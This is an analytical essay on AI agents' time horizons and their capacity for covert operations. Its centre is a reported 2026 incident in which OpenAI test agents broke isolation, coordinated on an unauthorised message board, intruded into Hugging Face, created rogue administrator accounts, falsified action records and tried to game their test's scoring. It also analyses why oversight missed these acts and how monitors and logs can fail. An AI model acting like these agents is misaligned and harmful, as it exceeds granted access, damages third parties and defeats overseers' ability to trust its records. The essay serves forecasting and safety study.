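| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two points per month are too few to test the shape of the curve, and the 80% horizons lie far below the two-hour tasks where these data begin. On METR's own tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace. At OpenAI, however, the odds of success grew 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones, which made the curve flatter. If that pattern is real, it complicates forecasts, because an agent's chance of getting through a long task by luck can improve quickly while its reliability improves slowly.

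Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Monitoring resembles an operation with little work spread over a long time, because a training run can last for weeks but needs only occasional attention. The high success rate suggests that agents can handle some work of that kind, though a training run also produces continuous readings that show when something has gone wrong.

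### Whether real work is falling further behind the benchmark

A 50% horizon of about two hours is far below the 30 to 40 hours that Benjamin Todd inferred for the best models from a capability index. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. At an 80% success rate, he estimates that the horizon for real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he infers from the benchmark trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

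The size of the gap depends partly on whose working time the companies estimate. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the code, correcting for the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and maintainers would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam allows for a tenfold difference between newcomers and experts and concludes, probably rightly, that it doesn't explain the whole gap.

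In its September post on the same subject, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Naam notes that the November update revised the methodology. An AI judge may accept work that only looks finished, and TechRadar reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also remove much of the work that is hardest to evaluate, which is the work most like a covert operation. Both problems would make agents look better than they are, so the true gap would be wider than it appears.

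The choice of tasks could distort the trend in either direction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents never improved, and always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks writing code for finished models. If researchers at first delegated only the coding, and later made monitoring 39% of their requests, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46%, which is nearly the whole improvement OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. But OpenAI also found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level work. If those tasks were harder than earlier ones of the same length, the success rates would understate the agents' progress.

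Naam's claim that the gap is growing is better supported at 80% success than at 50%. On the rough figures above, the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled every five months, so the gap nearly doubles each year if benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, but shrinks if they double every seven. At 80% success, the gap grows more than sixfold a year at the faster benchmark pace. Seven months of data from one company is too little to show which pace will last.

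An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could fulfil. If 15% of requests are impossible as worded, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its horizon can stay short even as its abilities improve. Naam raises his estimate for OpenAI to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and reports that different assumptions about them don't change his conclusions much.

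The 50% trend is a reasonable guide to the technical part of a covert operation that needs only one lucky success. Naam's slower trend is more relevant when a single mistake could end the operation at many points, and the benchmark trend would make such an operation seem feasible too early.

### Longer projects under supervision

OpenAI makes larger claims about agents that work with people. In September, it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those tasks are roughly ten times as long as the two-hour horizon for unaided work. Human help could account for much of the difference, since over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention.

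*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in detail what people do in such a project. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August studying how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Their material included about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which directed further agents. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credit, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

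Some of that analysis was wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. Wijk and colleagues thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation so quickly without AI.

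The investigators chose the questions, checked samples of the agents' work, rewrote their instructions and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They also devised a way to reconstruct when each action had happened, then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions to test the method. The project is evidence that agents can contribute to work lasting several days, but it also shows that much of the error correction can come from people a covert agent would have to avoid.

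### The Hugging Face intrusion and what preceded it

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, but meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. From 8 July, the agents got round both restrictions. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

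The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they went from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was responsible.

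OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July. Staff were investigating an alert from the day before about activity on OpenAI's own systems when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

This was the most serious of several related episodes. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the end of Hugging Face's access. That date and the details of concealment come from Wijk and colleagues.

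| Episode | When the agents acted | When people noticed | Concealment and traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages between agents | From 12 May | A team saw some of the activity around 26 May | Readable notes on a shared service |
| Takeover of an internal software service | 26 June to 4 July | An alert on 27 June did not stop the test; staff recognised the takeover on 5 July | An unauthorised account and altered settings, which staff found when they investigated |
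| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July, after preparation from 8 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI traced the agents on 20 July | Small tests of falsifying records; a misleading description of a code change |
| Actions against OpenAI's own systems | 9 to 19 July, in separate runs | An alert on 19 July | 22 unauthorised administrator accounts |

Two other cases from 2026 took longer to come to light. An agent's unauthorised access to a Medicare portal on 18 June became known in August, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents in its own tests that went back to April. Anthropic may have discovered those incidents well before it disclosed them.

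### What carried over from one agent to the next

The episodes at OpenAI are among the few records of agents continuing unauthorised work after individual runs ended. The agent that started the main message board in July had been given a task that could not be done as intended. About ten hours later, it handed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which passed work on to others. Long-running agents also recruited agents near the end of their budgets to try experiments that might ruin the recruits' own chances on the test.

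Written messages thus served as a shared memory for the agents. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's services. They did not need to remember the earlier work or be told about it in advance. If overseers stop one group of agents but leave its files in place, the next group may therefore be able to use most of the first group's progress.

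Some of the behaviour may also have survived in the models themselves. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, made changes to stop the misuse, and resumed its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had devised another way to leave messages. OpenAI points out that the agents' model had been trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. This is consistent with the idea that copies of a model can return to the same plan without written instructions, but agents facing the same obstacle might instead have invented the same solution afresh.

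Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. All the central coordinators they had identified in the attack were among those that stopped. The message board remained, but activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the agents had found little there to help them with their tests.

The agents also shared an error that nobody pointed out. They believed that the scoring system would check how they had got their answers, but OpenAI had never put such a check in place. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out a general way to produce the answers their tests required, but because of this belief they did not use it and spent days trying to defeat the check. The same error led hundreds of agents to carry out the difficult intrusion into Hugging Face, which was mainly an attempt to find out how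 the scoring system worked.

The agents did the technical work far better than they judged what people were checking. Having more agents did not correct their false belief, because they all learned it from the same sources and from one another. In a covert operation, such a belief could cause needless risks or fatal carelessness.

### Late discovery and the ability to keep a secret

Nine days passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's discovery. That delay could have resulted from skilful concealment or from inattentive overseers, so it is not a reliable measure of how long the agents could stay hidden.

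Suppose a skilful agent has a 90% chance of going unnoticed for a week, however closely people watch it. A careless agent has the same chance under lax oversight, but only a 10% chance under close oversight. If oversight was close, a week without discovery multiplies the odds that the agent was skilful by nine. If there was an 80% chance that oversight was lax, the same week multiplies those odds by only about 1.2.

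Much of the evidence suggests that oversight at OpenAI was lax. The alert of 27 June led responders to the message board within a day of the first takeover, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or that the communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the agents escaped notice partly because they were running without those guardrails.

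Hugging Face did not know about OpenAI's tests, and it cut the agents off about two days after their first commands on its systems. That is much less than the 14-day median for intrusions in Mandiant's data, but these agents made little effort to avoid detection. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. An agent that took a few actions a week would have been much harder for Hugging Face's security staff to detect.

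The agents did try to conceal some things. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, they made the record of an action differ from what had happened. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but acknowledged that they might have missed subtler examples. At least a fifth of the agents expressed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Those that explained why wanted to fool the automated scoring system, not people. They left their written reasoning alone, apparently because they assumed that the scoring system would not read it.

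Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how well they could have deceived people if they had tried. It does show that agents in mid-2026 could falsify parts of the records that overseers rely on. A forecaster who assumed that logs would always be accurate would overestimate the chance of detection, even though these agents left more than enough evidence to expose themselves.

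The attack is also some evidence that copies of one model may include few dissenters. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the activity was out of scope and unethical. However, these agents had already joined a board devoted to cheating, so they were not a random sample of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

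Oversight will have to cover a growing amount of work. Infobae reports that in October, an average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined 46 hours or so per calendar day, equivalent to 5.7 eight-hour working days. Nobody can read all of that work, so companies will increasingly depend on automated monitors. The errors and charitable descriptions in the Hugging Face investigation show that AI reviewers can miss important things even when people have told them what to look for.

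### The cases that are missing

Like Mandiant's data, these records contain only cases that somebody discovered, which makes them especially misleading about long operations.

Suppose agents start unauthorised operations at a steady rate throughout a year. Half are easy to find, with a median time to discovery of 14 days, and half are well hidden, with a median of two years. By the end of the year, people would have discovered 94% of the easy cases but only 15% of the well-hidden ones. Well-hidden operations would make up about one in seven of the known cases, although they were half of all operations. Nearly all the recorded discovery times would be short, so an observer might conclude that agents couldn't stay hidden for long.

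The lack of known months-long operations in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none took place, and it doesn't suggest that any did. Longer records would help, since a two-year operation that began in 2026 has a good chance of appearing in the data by 2028, but only if companies keep their logs and go back to search them.

The known cases are unrepresentative in other ways. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had a reason to look for ways to cheat. Most commercial agents have different safeguards and more achievable tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a full investigation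 should answer, including whether the agents would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. That question was outside the scope of the August investigation.

A forecaster also cannot treat the total time that many agents spent on an attack as the length of one operation. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted three days, although its 700 agents would have put in 2,100 agent-days, or almost six years, if all of them had worked throughout. The intrusion shows that agents can divide a large unauthorised project among themselves, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached some milestones that a single long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have. But none of the agents had to keep a false story consistent for months, or wait several weeks and then return to a plan without attracting attention.

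The number of incidents is also a poor measure of the trend. Infobae reports that agent running time per researcher at OpenAI grew elevenfold between May and October. If every hour of running time carried the same small risk of an unauthorised operation, the number of incidents per researcher would also have grown elevenfold, even if no agent had become better at carrying out or hiding such an operation.
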